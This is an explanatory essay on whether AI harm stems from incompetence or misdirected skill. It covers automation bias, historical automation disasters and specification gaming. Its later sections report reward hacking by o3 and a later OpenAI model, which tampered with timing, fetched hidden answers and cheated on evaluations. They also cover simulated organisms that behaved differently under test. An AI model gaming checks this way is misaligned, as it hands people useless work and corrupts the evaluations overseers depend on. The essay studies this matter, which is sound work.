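Experience helped, but even the most experienced group was wrong more often than right when the advice was bad. Some of the wrongly rated images may have been hard to rate anyway, and the study had no comparison group that read them without advice.

Language models can mislead doctors in the same way. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, who had all taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered checking its output. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73% on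 diagnostic accuracy, while those with error-free recommendations scored 85%.

This trial compares bad advice with good advice, so it can't show that the doctors would have done better without ChatGPT. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023), an earlier experiment, compared management consultants who used GPT-4 with others who worked without it, on a business problem chosen because GPT-4 tended to get it wrong. About 84% of the consultants without GPT-4 found the right answer, compared with 60% to 70% of those who used it. Brief training in how to use the model did not help. On other tasks, which suited the model, consultants who used it did much better than those who didn't. The consultants who used it went wrong because they could not tell which kind of task they had.

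*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, a Wharton study published in January 2026, uses the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny. Shaw and Nave gave ordinary participants reasoning puzzles and secretly controlled whether their chatbot was right. Compared with people who had no chatbot, access to one raised accuracy by 25 percentage points when it was right and lowered it by 15 when it was wrong. Participants with the chatbot were also more confident in their answers, even after it had misled them. The study therefore better supports the explanation that users don't know when the AI is wrong than the claim, made in a report on the study by the US military news site Defense One (2026), that they follow the AI even when they know it is wrong.

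Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2025) found a smaller effect when they had 28 pathology experts estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with advice from an AI system. The experts abandoned an initially correct estimate after wrong advice in about 7% of cases, and their overall accuracy improved. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison with the mammograms, but the order of judgment and advice may matter. A pathologist who has already made her own estimate can compare it with the machine's, whereas a radiologist who sees the machine's rating first may never form an independent opinion.

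### When people trust machines too little

People often trust machines too little, which makes premise 2 harder to defend. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked people to predict things such as how well business students would do, with money at stake. Participants could rely on their own forecasts or a statistical model's. Those who had watched the model make forecasts were less likely to choose it, although it was more accurate than they were and many had seen it do better. They gave up on the model more quickly than on a person who made larger mistakes.

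Logg, Minson and Moore found the reverse in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019). In one experiment, people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, then received advice and could change their guess. Everyone received the same number, but some heard that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. Those who thought it came from an algorithm moved their guess about 45% of the way towards it, compared with 30% for the others. People's preference for the algorithm weakened when the alternative was their own judgment. Experts in national security relied on the algorithm less than ordinary people did, and their forecasts were less accurate as a result.

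These findings are compatible because Logg and colleagues' participants had not seen the algorithm fail, while many of Dietvorst and colleagues' had. People seem to start with some trust in a machine, at least for numerical questions, and lose it quickly once they notice mistakes. A bad forecast becomes obvious when the result comes in, but a hallucinated reference can go unnoticed if the reader doesn't check it. Algorithm aversion therefore protects people best from a machine that fails often and openly, but most proponents of the incompetence argument are not worried about that kind of machine.

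Surveys suggest that many people distrust AI in general, but this distrust doesn't always lead to caution at work. The Pew Research Center found in 2025 that 50% of US adults were more concerned than excited about AI's growing use in daily life, and only 10% were more excited than concerned. *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries by Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, found that only 46% were willing to trust AI systems. Yet 66% of the employees who used AI said they had relied on its output without evaluating it. Similarly, in Stack Overflow's 2025 survey of developers, 46% distrusted the accuracy of AI tools and 33% trusted it, but 84% used such tools or planned to.

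Someone can distrust a tool and still not check its output because checking takes longer than doing the job by hand, or because a deadline is close. Employers can also require staff to follow a tool they distrust. In 2023 the medical news site STAT reported that managers at naviHealth, owned by the insurer UnitedHealth, had told staff to keep patients' stays in rehabilitation within 1% of the length that an algorithm predicted. An employee who overrode a prediction she thought was wrong risked her job. UnitedHealth said that the tool was only a guide and did not decide coverage.

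In the model, employees who review a machine's output catch a smaller share of its errors when they trust the machine, and also when they aren't free to disagree with it. The second kind of reliance isn't automation bias, because it doesn't depend on what the employee believes.

### A false report about a Chinese ship

*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 2026) describes a report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. The report circulated across the US military that spring, during the war with Iran. Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* summarises the rest of CNN's account. An analyst at Special Operations Command had asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified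 the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report. Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship, and aircraft were in the air, when officials looked at the report more closely and discovered the mistake.

The second use of AI may have mattered as much as the first. An officer who saw a chatbot's answer on a screen might have asked where it came from. In the usual format, the answer looked like a document analysts had already checked. Length and confident wording make people trust a chatbot's answers more, and an official format probably does the same for readers who don't know a chatbot was involved.

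CNN's sources were anonymous, the Pentagon did not comment, and CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying. One source said the report "almost started a war", but nobody can know how China would have responded to a boarding. A human check did stop the operation, although very late.

The conditions that produced the error remain. Officials told CNN that the government has no single standard for verifying AI-generated information, according to Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’*. Some also said the technology was putting pressure on analysts to work faster, and several sources thought younger analysts were more likely to trust it without enough scrutiny. Use is also growing quickly. The Pentagon said more than 1.3 million people had used GenAI.mil, its platform for such tools, within five months, according to TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified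 a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials*. It is unclear whether the analyst used that platform or a commercial chatbot. But if use grows this fast, even a small error rate will produce many wrong answers for someone to catch.

### Whether human review is enough

The usual remedy is to keep a "human in the loop", meaning a person who must approve a machine's output before anything happens. That person can catch errors only if they have time to check, evidence that doesn't come from the machine, and the authority to disagree. Often at least one of these is missing. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months after a program flagged them, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna called the article biased and incomplete. If the figure is right, hardly any of those claims received a medical review, even though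 a doctor approved every rejection.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for human oversight and found little evidence that people can do what most of them ask. He also thinks these policies can make things worse, because an agency can defend a bad algorithm by pointing to the person who approves its output. That person may then take the blame for errors she had no realistic chance of catching. Green would require an agency to show that an algorithm suits the job and that the proposed oversight works before using either.

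Reviewers also introduce errors by overruling the machine when it is right. Suppose the insurance office hires reviewers who catch all 100 of the new program's errors but wrongly reverse 2% of its 9,900 correct decisions. They remove 100 errors and add 198. Participants in the study by Steyvers and colleagues had this problem when they overruled a language model, because they were right less often than the model. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) found that, on average across 106 experiments, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to beat both when the people were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Human review is therefore most useful when the reviewer is better at the task than the machine, which becomes less common as machines improve.

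Some ways of organising the review work better than others. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found in a later experiment that people made fewer errors when they expected to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. In another of their experiments, two-person crews were as likely as individuals to miss events that the aid failed to report and to follow its wrong instructions. Warning people about automation bias made them less likely to follow wrong instructions but no better at noticing what the aid had missed.

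Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested designs that make people think before they see the AI's answer, for example by asking for their own decision first. These designs reduced overreliance more than simply explaining the AI's advice did, but users gave the worst ratings to the ones that reduced it most. Software companies have a reason to avoid designs that users dislike, and an office that bought the software to save time will lose some of that saving. Asking the chatbot whether it is sure is quicker but much less useful, because it may just agree with the user. A Princeton study mentioned in Defense One found that this sycophancy gives people false confidence.

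Managers who rely on human review should at least measure how well it works. Airports do this by adding fake images of weapons to the X-rays that baggage screeners see, which shows how many the screeners miss. It also makes targets less rare, and experiments by Wolfe and colleagues suggest that this should keep screeners more alert. The insurance office could plant 100 wrong decisions among its claims. If the staff caught only 20, their manager would know that most of the program's errors were probably getting through, although the test would cover only the kinds of error that somebody had thought of.

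## Automation disasters before chatbots

Before chatbots, people relied on machines that turned out to be unfit for the job, and some of those people died. Writers who think incompetent machines are the main danger often cite such cases as proof. Investigators have studied most of these cases closely, so readers can ask whether the machine lacked competence, whether people trusted it too much, and whether a more intelligent machine would have avoided the harm.

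### Therac-25

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) built the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine for cancer. Hospitals in the United States and Canada installed eleven, and between June 1985 and January 1987 the machines gave six patients massive overdoses. Leveson points out in *Medical Devices* that there was never an official investigation. Leveson and Turner pieced together the standard account, *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993), from lawsuits and regulators' files.

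The machine could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. X-rays needed an electron beam about 100 times stronger, which hit a target and then passed through a filter that absorbed much of the radiation. If the strong beam came on without the target and filter in place, it could kill the patient.

On March 21, 1986, an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron. She was an experienced typist, and she corrected the letter and pressed return through the other fields before the machine had finished setting its magnets, which took about eight seconds. One part of the program used the corrected entry and moved the equipment into position for electrons. Another part had already read the original entry and left the beam at X-ray strength. The program did not check that the two settings matched.

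The patient felt something like an electric shock. The operator couldn't see or hear him, because the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken. Her screen showed "Malfunction 54", which the manual did not explain, and a dose far below the one she had entered. She pressed the key to continue, and the machine fired again. According to Leveson and Turner, later simulations indicated a dose of 16,500 to 25,000 rads, roughly 90 to 140 times what he should have received. He died five months later. Within three weeks of the accident, the same operator made the same correction for another patient, who also died. A third patient died after a different bug caused an overdose in Yakima, Washington, in January 1987.

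The operator testified that she had learned in training that an overdose was virtually impossible. She was also used to harmless stoppages, and a therapist at another clinic reported about 40 low-dose malfunctions on some days. AECL trusted the machine even more. Its 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors. When the Yakima hospital asked about an earlier patient's burns, AECL replied in February 1986 that the machine could not have caused them and that there had apparently been no similar injuries, although it already knew about one in Hamilton, Ontario.

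An older model, the Therac-20, had the same bug. At the University of Chicago, it blew fuses as often as three times a week when new students were learning to use it, because they made so many typing mistakes. But nobody was hurt, because separate circuits prevented the beam from turning on. When AECL designed the Therac-25, it replaced many of these hardware protections with software. The patients in Tyler therefore needed hardware protection more than a smarter computer. In *The Therac-25* (2017), Leveson warned that where hardware backups survive, software often controls them too.

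### The Patriot at Dhahran

On February 25, 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks near Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, killing 28 Americans. The Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure* reported 97 people wounded. A Patriot missile battery was supposed to defend the area but did not fire. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the GAO, the investigative office of the US Congress, traced the failure to how the system's computer handled time.

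After the radar detected a possible Scud, the computer predicted where it would be next and searched only that area. The computer counted time in tenths of a second and multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. In binary, 0.1 has infinitely many digits, as 1/3 does in decimal, and the computer kept only as many as fitted into 24 bits. The stored value was too small by a factor of about 2⁻²⁰, or one part in a million. After 100 hours, the error was

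3,600,000 ticks × 0.1 × 2⁻²⁰ ≈ 0.343 seconds

The search area moved further from the missile the longer the system ran:

| Hours running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift in search area (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

These are GAO's figures, and the distances imply a missile travelling at about 2,000 metres per second. A worked example from Florida State University uses 1,676 metres per second, which would make the last shift about 575 metres. Either shift would make the system lose a Scud. GAO found that this would happen after about 20 hours of running, and the battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100.

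A slow clock shouldn't have mattered, however, because the computer needed only the time between two radar readings. If both readings were slow by the same amount, the errors would cancel. Skeel explains in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* (1992) that they didn't cancel because programmers had written a more accurate time conversion to cope with fast missiles but hadn't inserted it everywhere it was needed. As a result, the computer subtracted an inaccurate time from an accurate one.

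The Patriot's designers expected it to shoot at aircraft over Europe and to stay in one place for only a few hours. Two weeks before the attack, Israeli data showed the search area drifting after eight hours. The Army corrected the software and warned users about "very long run times", but it did not say how long that was because officials presumed nobody would run the system long enough to make it fail. A restart, which took 60 to 90 seconds, would have reset the clock. The corrected software reached Dhahran the day after the attack. The soldiers might have died even with a perfect clock because, as Skeel notes, there were serious doubts that Patriots could hit Scuds at all.

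### Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a US brokerage that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes how the firm lost more than $460 million in one morning.

In late July 2012, a technician copied new code to seven of the eight servers that sent Knight's orders to the market, but missed the eighth. That server still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the setting that had once switched that function on. A counter had originally stopped the function once it had bought or sold enough shares, but Knight moved the counter in 2005 without testing whether the function still worked.

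On August 1, customer orders reached the eighth server and activated the old function, which kept trading because the counter no longer stopped it. In 45 minutes, 212 orders led to more than 4 million trades. Staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the other seven servers, which activated the old function there as well. Knight lost about $10 million per minute of trading.

Before the market opened, Knight's system had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but they did not usually treat such messages as alerts. The account where the unwanted shares accumulated had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it did not stop trading. The SEC concluded that a "simple double-check" of the installation could have averted the episode, and Knight paid it a $12 million penalty. Although Knight had trusted its automated trading too much in general, it had not trusted the old function,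 because nobody there realised it could still run.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s and mounted them further forward, which changed how the plane handled when its nose was high. To make it handle more like the older planes, Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down if the plane met the oncoming air at too steep an angle. The plane had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS used only one at a time.

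On October 29, 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX took off from Jakarta with an angle-of-attack sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. According to Indonesia's accident investigators, MCAS, an automated flight-control system, pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and the pilots fought it until they lost control. All 189 people died. On the plane's previous flight, with a third pilot in the cockpit, the crew had faced the same fault, switched off the motor that MCAS used, and landed safely. On March 10, 2019, a false sensor reading activated MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, and 157 people died.

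The Lion Air pilots could hardly have overtrusted MCAS, because Boeing had not described it in their manuals. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise and correct a malfunction within seconds. A US House committee found in 2020 that one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and considered the result catastrophic. Boeing did not tell the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) about this test, and the agency relied heavily on the company's own safety work. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS.

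Boeing made a simple fix to the software, which now compares the two sensors and does not activate MCAS if they disagree by more than a few degrees.

### The Uber car in Tempe

In March 2018 a modified Volvo that Uber was testing as a self-driving car killed a 49-year-old woman as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. Insurance Journal's *New NTSB Report in Fatal Crash in Arizona Involving Autonomous Vehicle* (2019) calls this the first US death involving a self-driving vehicle. An Uber employee was in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency.

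The National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) found that Uber's test car detected a pedestrian 5.6 seconds before it hit her. She was then some 350 feet away, and a hard stop at that speed takes only about 100 feet on a dry road. But the software classified her first as a vehicle, and later as an unknown object and a cyclist. Each time the label changed, it discarded the record of her earlier movements, so it never predicted her path. It registered that a crash was imminent only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had designed the car not to brake hard when braking could no longer prevent a crash, and left the response to the employee behind the wheel. She was looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show, and looked up about a second before the car hit the pedestrian at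 39 mph.

The NTSB named the employee's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and thought an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. It also blamed Uber's inadequate safety culture. Uber had cut the staff in each car from two to one and rarely reviewed video of them. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, but the employee pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Ben Green has warned that a human supervisor can end up taking the blame for a badly designed system. This case fits his warning only partly, since she had a realistic chance to prevent the crash.

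Uber's system was the only one of these machines that had learned from data, and its error was the closest to what Kleinberg and Mullainathan feared. It failed to recognise a pedestrian outside a crosswalk. Better software would have recognised her, but the Volvo's own emergency braking, a much simpler system, might also have prevented the collision. Uber had disabled that braking while its own system was driving. In simulations Volvo later ran for the investigators, the emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations.

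### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019 the Australian government used an automated scheme known as Robodebt to find people it had supposedly overpaid in welfare benefits. The scheme took a person's annual income from tax records, divided it by 26, and compared the result with the income the person had reported for each fortnight.

Suppose a man earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost his job, claimed benefits and truthfully reported no income for the other half. His annual income was A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight. The scheme would treat him as having hidden A$1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights he was out of work. He would then have to prove otherwise, perhaps with payslips several years old.

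Officials used to check such discrepancies by hand. Automation raised the number of cases from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week. When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, it found that the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. A royal commission, which reported in 2023, heard from two mothers whose sons had killed themselves after receiving debt notices.

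The program did its arithmetic correctly, and it probably did not mislead officials. Government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that using averages in this way would be unlawful unless the law changed. The government expected the scheme to save a lot of money. A more intelligent program might have flagged the problem, but the scheme went ahead even though the lawyers had already flagged it.

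### Missile warnings

Bundy used the example of President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, which did not lead to a disaster. Proposed in 1983, it was meant to detect Soviet missiles from satellites and destroy them with lasers before they reached orbit. The system would have had only seconds to act, too little time for a person to approve its decision. Bundy and other computer scientists argued that its most likely result was a false alarm that started the nuclear war it was supposed to prevent. Bundy says that British defence scientists privately agreed.

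In the 1960 false alarm caused by the moon, a person considered context that the warning system did not. According to Ahuja, the deputy commander, Roy Slemon, reasoned that the Soviet Union was unlikely to attack while its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York. Slemon also knew that the system had been running for only four days. A more intelligent machine could perhaps have taken both facts into account, but Slemon had enough time to do so himself.

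### What the cases have in common

| Case | Did the system lack competence? | Was it overtrusted? | Would a more intelligent system have avoided the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therac-25 | Yes, its settings could contradict each other | Yes, by operators and especially AECL | Probably, but so would hardware protections |
| Patriot | Yes, after about 20 hours | Yes, by officials who assumed short run times | Perhaps, but so might a restart |
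| Knight Capital | Yes, once the old function ran | In general, though nobody knew about the old function | Probably, but so would a second technician |
| 737 MAX | Yes, it acted on a single sensor | Yes, by Boeing and the FAA, but not by the Lion Air pilots | Probably, but so would comparing two sensors |
| Uber | Yes, it misjudged a pedestrian | Yes, by the employee and Uber | Probably, but so might ordinary emergency braking |
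| Robodebt | It followed a bad rule correctly | Doubtful, since lawyers had warned officials | Only if officials had listened to it |
| 1960 missile alarm | Yes, it mistook the moon for missiles | No | Perhaps, but a person prevented the harm |

These cases support premise 3, that machines' errors cause serious harm, and mostly support premise 2, that people give machines authority they are not fit to have. They give less support to Domingos's remedy of building smarter machines, because in nearly every case a cheap, unintelligent safeguard would probably have prevented the disaster, but somebody had removed it or never installed it.

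A critic could object that these were failures of design and management, so calling the machines stupid is misleading. Leveson and Turner make a similar point about the Therac-25, arguing that people who blame only the bug will not prevent the next accident. They also say that most computer-related accidents come from flawed requirements rather than coding errors. Most of this is compatible with the incompetence argument, which is about the authority people give machines. MCAS is a good example, since Boeing let it push a plane's nose down based on one sensor. Robodebt fits less well, because officials who go ahead despite legal warnings might do the same harm with a competent machine.

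The cases are also weak evidence about AI in particular, because only the Uber car used machine learning. Engineers could find the missing check in the Therac-25 and the inaccurate conversion in the Patriot because people had written the code. A learned system may have no faulty line of code to find, so the older cases may make incompetent AI look easier to repair than it is.

### Arguing from disasters

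A list of disasters can't show how often automation fails, because it leaves out the uses that went well, which don't prompt inquiries. The hospital in Tyler had treated more than 500 patients with its Therac-25 before the first overdose there. The NTSB told the Senate that 36,560 people died on US roads in 2018 and that human error was behind most of the crashes, but each of those deaths received far less attention than the one in Tempe. These figures don't show that Uber's car was safer than a human driver, because that comparison requires deaths per mile for both.

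In an essay for Edge, Richard Thaler called the stock-market crash of 2010 "artificial stupidity", but he was more worried about people refusing to let computers do routine jobs, such as choosing whom to hire, even though simple statistical models do them better. If he is right, this refusal also causes harm, but not through accidents that can be investigated.

Hindsight also makes the warnings look clearer than they were. Knight's staff ignored 97 emails that turned out to matter, but investigators have no reason to count the thousands of automated messages that people ignore without consequence.

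Sometimes there is enough evidence to estimate how often a system will fail. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA calculated that the 737 MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if Boeing did not fix MCAS. An estimate like this supports the incompetence argument much better than a single crash does, because it can be compared with other planes' safety records.

A list of automation accidents can be too short because some accidents go unrecognised. When a woman in Yakima developed striped burns after treatment on the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine in 1985, the hospital suspected her heating pad and X-rayed it, but its wires did not match the pattern of the burns. The manufacturer, AECL, had ruled out the machine, so the staff recorded the cause as unknown. They recognised the injury as an overdose only after another patient was injured there about a year later.

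## Whether gaming an objective is stupidity

Robodebt's program correctly applied a bad rule. A learning system can do harm in a similar way, except that it finds the harmful behaviour by itself. Its designers write an objective, and the system finds a way to score well that defeats the objective's purpose. Researchers call this specification gaming, or reward hacking.

Some critics think the incompetence argument gets gaming backwards, because a system that games its objective is very good at achieving what its designers specified. The distinction affects the remedy, since making systems more capable should reduce gaming if it comes from a lack of competence, but may increase it if the system is competently pursuing the wrong goal.

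### The boat that never finished

The best-known example is a program that learned to play the boat-racing video game CoastRunners, described in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). The program learned by trial and error, repeating whatever earned it more reward. Players are supposed to finish the race quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, and OpenAI used those points as the reward. The program found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and steered the boat in circles to keep hitting them. The boat caught fire, rammed other boats and never finished the race, but it scored about 20% more than human players on average.

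DeepMind (2020) describes the points as a shaping reward, an extra reward for steps towards the real goal. Shaping rewards make learning easier, but they can change which behaviour earns the most. Designers can avoid this by giving every position on the course a value, Φ, that rises towards the finish line. In the simplest version, each move then earns

reward = Φ(new position) − Φ(old position)

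A boat that completes a circle ends up where it started, so its rewards add up to zero. But the designers need to know which positions are better than others, which is easy on a race course and much harder for a job such as writing good software.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), by Lehman, Clune and colleagues, collects similar stories about programs that improve through random variation and selection. In one, programs played a kind of tic-tac-toe against each other on an unlimited board. One program evolved to place its mark absurdly far away. Its opponents ran out of memory trying to represent such a large board, crashed, and forfeited the game.

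The researcher Charles Ofria wanted to stop simulated organisms from evolving to reproduce faster. He tested each mutant separately and deleted any that reproduced faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise the test conditions and stop reproducing there, but kept evolving to reproduce faster outside the tests. They were short computer programs that could not have known what a test was, so behaviour that looks like deception doesn't always require understanding.

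### Pinker's objection

In the best-known stories about superintelligence, a machine takes its instructions too literally. In Bostrom's paper-clip story, for example, it turns everything into paper clips, including people. Pinker, in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, argues that such stories contradict themselves, because the machine would have to be brilliant enough to take over the world yet idiotic enough to misunderstand a simple request. In his view, working out what a speaker means and balancing conflicting goals are part of intelligence, rather than separate features that an engineer might forget to install. He also doubts that people clever enough to build such a machine would give it that much control without testing it.

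Pinker wrote this for a collection of essays inspired by the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who was more worried than Pinker. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), Wiener warned that if people cannot easily interrupt a machine, they had better be sure the purpose they put into it is the one they really want. He compared the danger to the story of the sorcerer's apprentice, whose enchanted broom keeps fetching water until the boy nearly drowns.

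Bostrom later called the general principle the orthogonality thesis: almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. In *Superintelligence* he argued that a machine might know what its programmers had meant but still have the goal they had actually written. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, often makes a comparison with contraception. People know that evolution gave them a sex drive because it led to children, but they still use contraceptives. The computer scientist Stuart Russell defines a machine's intelligence by how well its actions achieve its objectives, which leaves open whether the objectives are good. He wants designers to build machines that are uncertain about what people want and therefore have a reason to ask.

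Whether the story contradicts itself depends on what "intelligence" means. If the word includes doing what people mean, then a machine that skilfully pursued something else would not be intelligent, but calling it an idiot would not make it less dangerous. Pinker points out that being smart is different from wanting something, so a clever machine need not want power. This counts against his own argument, because a clever machine need not want to follow instructions either.

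His argument about misunderstanding is stronger. Current language models are good at inferring what people mean, and few would take a request for paper clips as literally as the broom took its orders. The orthogonality thesis is also only a claim about what is possible, so it doesn't show whether, or how often, a system trained to be helpful will end up with harmful goals.

### What would count as evidence

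The two readings predict different things about real systems:

| What to look for | If gaming is incompetence | If gaming is skill at the wrong goal |
|---|---|---|
| Does the system know that the behaviour is unwanted? | No | Often yes |
| What happens as capability rises? | Gaming becomes rarer | Gaming continues or becomes more elaborate |
| Do repeated runs go wrong in the same way? | No, errors are scattered | Yes, they serve the same unwanted end |

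"Know" here means only that a model gives the right answer when someone asks, or writes it down while working on the problem. This definition does not settle whether the model understands.

### Whether models know

*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that tests what AI models can do, has the most direct evidence on this. Most of its examples come from o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. In one task, o3 had to write a fast program for a calculation. Instead, its program looked up the correct answer, which the scoring software had already worked out, and tampered with the timing so that it seemed almost instant. METR then asked o3 ten times whether this fitted the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time.

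METR contrasts o3 with the boat, whose program had no general knowledge of what the objects in the game represented or how people meant the game to be played. The program therefore could not have known that it was gaming anything. Stupidity is a reasonable explanation for the boat's behavior, but it doesn't explain o3's.

Other examples are less clear. On some tasks, when asked, o3 reliably said that its shortcut was what the user wanted. On one set of coding problems, it often assumed that the answers were stored where it could read them and wrote code to fetch them, but none were stored. METR counted this as reward hacking, though it was also a mistake. In another task, models used operations that the instructions had forbidden, and METR could not tell whether they were ignoring the rule or had forgotten it.

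An answer given afterwards also doesn't prove that o3 was considering the user's intention when it acted. With OpenAI's help, METR checked the intermediate steps o3 wrote before some of its answers. In the cases METR flagged and reviewed, those steps contained the same reasoning about the shortcut as the answers. This shows that the shortcuts weren't accidental, but not that o3 considered them cheating.

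If o3 had misread the task, clearer instructions should have helped. METR added various instructions to one task and ran each version 20 times. Some of the results appear in MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026). With the original wording, o3 planned to game the task in 80% of runs, compared with 95% when the prompt asked it to use only methods the designer probably intended. That is a difference of three runs, so it doesn't show that the instruction backfired, but the instruction clearly didn't solve the problem. When METR presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 still planned to cheat in 14 of 20 runs. METR thinks that o3 may have treated the tasks as a game in which unusual solutions were allowed, and that even the scientific version probably looked contrived.

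### Whether gaming grows with capability

In 2025, METR had the impression that o3 gamed tasks substantially more often than earlier models, although it had not measured this. METR found gaming in 0.7% of o3's runs on one set of software tasks and in at least 30% of its runs on a set of AI research tasks. It suggests that the rate may have been higher on the research tasks because o3 could see the entire scoring program.

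A year later, gaming had become common enough to spoil one of the field's main measurements. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that the model completes at a stated success rate, here 50%. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task the model extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. The resulting time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored such runs:

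| How METR scores cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those runs out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measure of the model's capabilities. A run that METR scores as a failure shows only that the model did not do the task honestly. The model may still have been able to, so 11.3 hours may be too low as a measure of capability. But it is the most relevant of the three figures for someone deciding how much work to hand over, because a program that only appears to pass its tests is useless to the person who ordered it.

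These results count against the prediction that gaming disappears as models improve, but they don't show that greater capability causes gaming. Reinforcement learning reinforces whatever earns a high score, including cheating, so a change in training could raise the rate of cheating even if capability stayed the same. METR also thinks the wording of its prompts affects how often models cheat.

A future fall in the rate would also be hard to interpret. If developers penalise the cheating they detect, a model may learn to cheat in ways they don't detect, much as Ofria's organisms passed his test without changing what they did outside it. METR therefore found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was so easy to see, and would worry more about a later model that showed much less.

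### Scattered errors and consistent ones

Statisticians have a standard way to separate consistent errors from scattered ones:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far a system's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers spread around their own average. For example, suppose that the right answer to a question is 10:

| The system's answers | Average | Bias² | Variance | Share of error from variance |
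|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 14 | 14 | 16 | 0 | 0% |
| 6 half the time, 14 half the time | 10 | 0 | 16 | 100% |
| 12 half the time, 16 half the time | 14 | 16 | 4 | 20% |

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) call the share in the last column "error-incoherence". They reasoned that a system pursuing the wrong goal should go wrong consistently, so most of its error should be bias, whereas the error of a "hot mess" should be mostly variance. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI reasoning models and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each.

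The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. This was partly because harder questions take longer, but it was also true within a single question. There, runs with longer reasoning varied more than runs with shorter reasoning, even though they were about as accurate.

Model size had a less consistent effect. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. Their errors were less scattered than those of smaller models on easy questions but tended to be more scattered on the hardest ones, though that trend was noisy. Averaging several attempts reduced the variance but not the bias, which is why voting helped with the Tower of Hanoi but would not have helped with the boat.

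Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. Their study is some of the best evidence for the incompetence argument, because it suggests that more capable systems could still fail unpredictably. But they acknowledge an important limitation: they believe none of their tasks had a badly specified objective, so the study didn't test the conditions that produce gaming. They distinguish between bias from a system failing to meet its training objective and bias from the objective failing to capture what people wanted. They expect variance and the first kind of bias to shrink as systems become more capable, and they worry that badly chosen objectives would then account for most of the remaining error.

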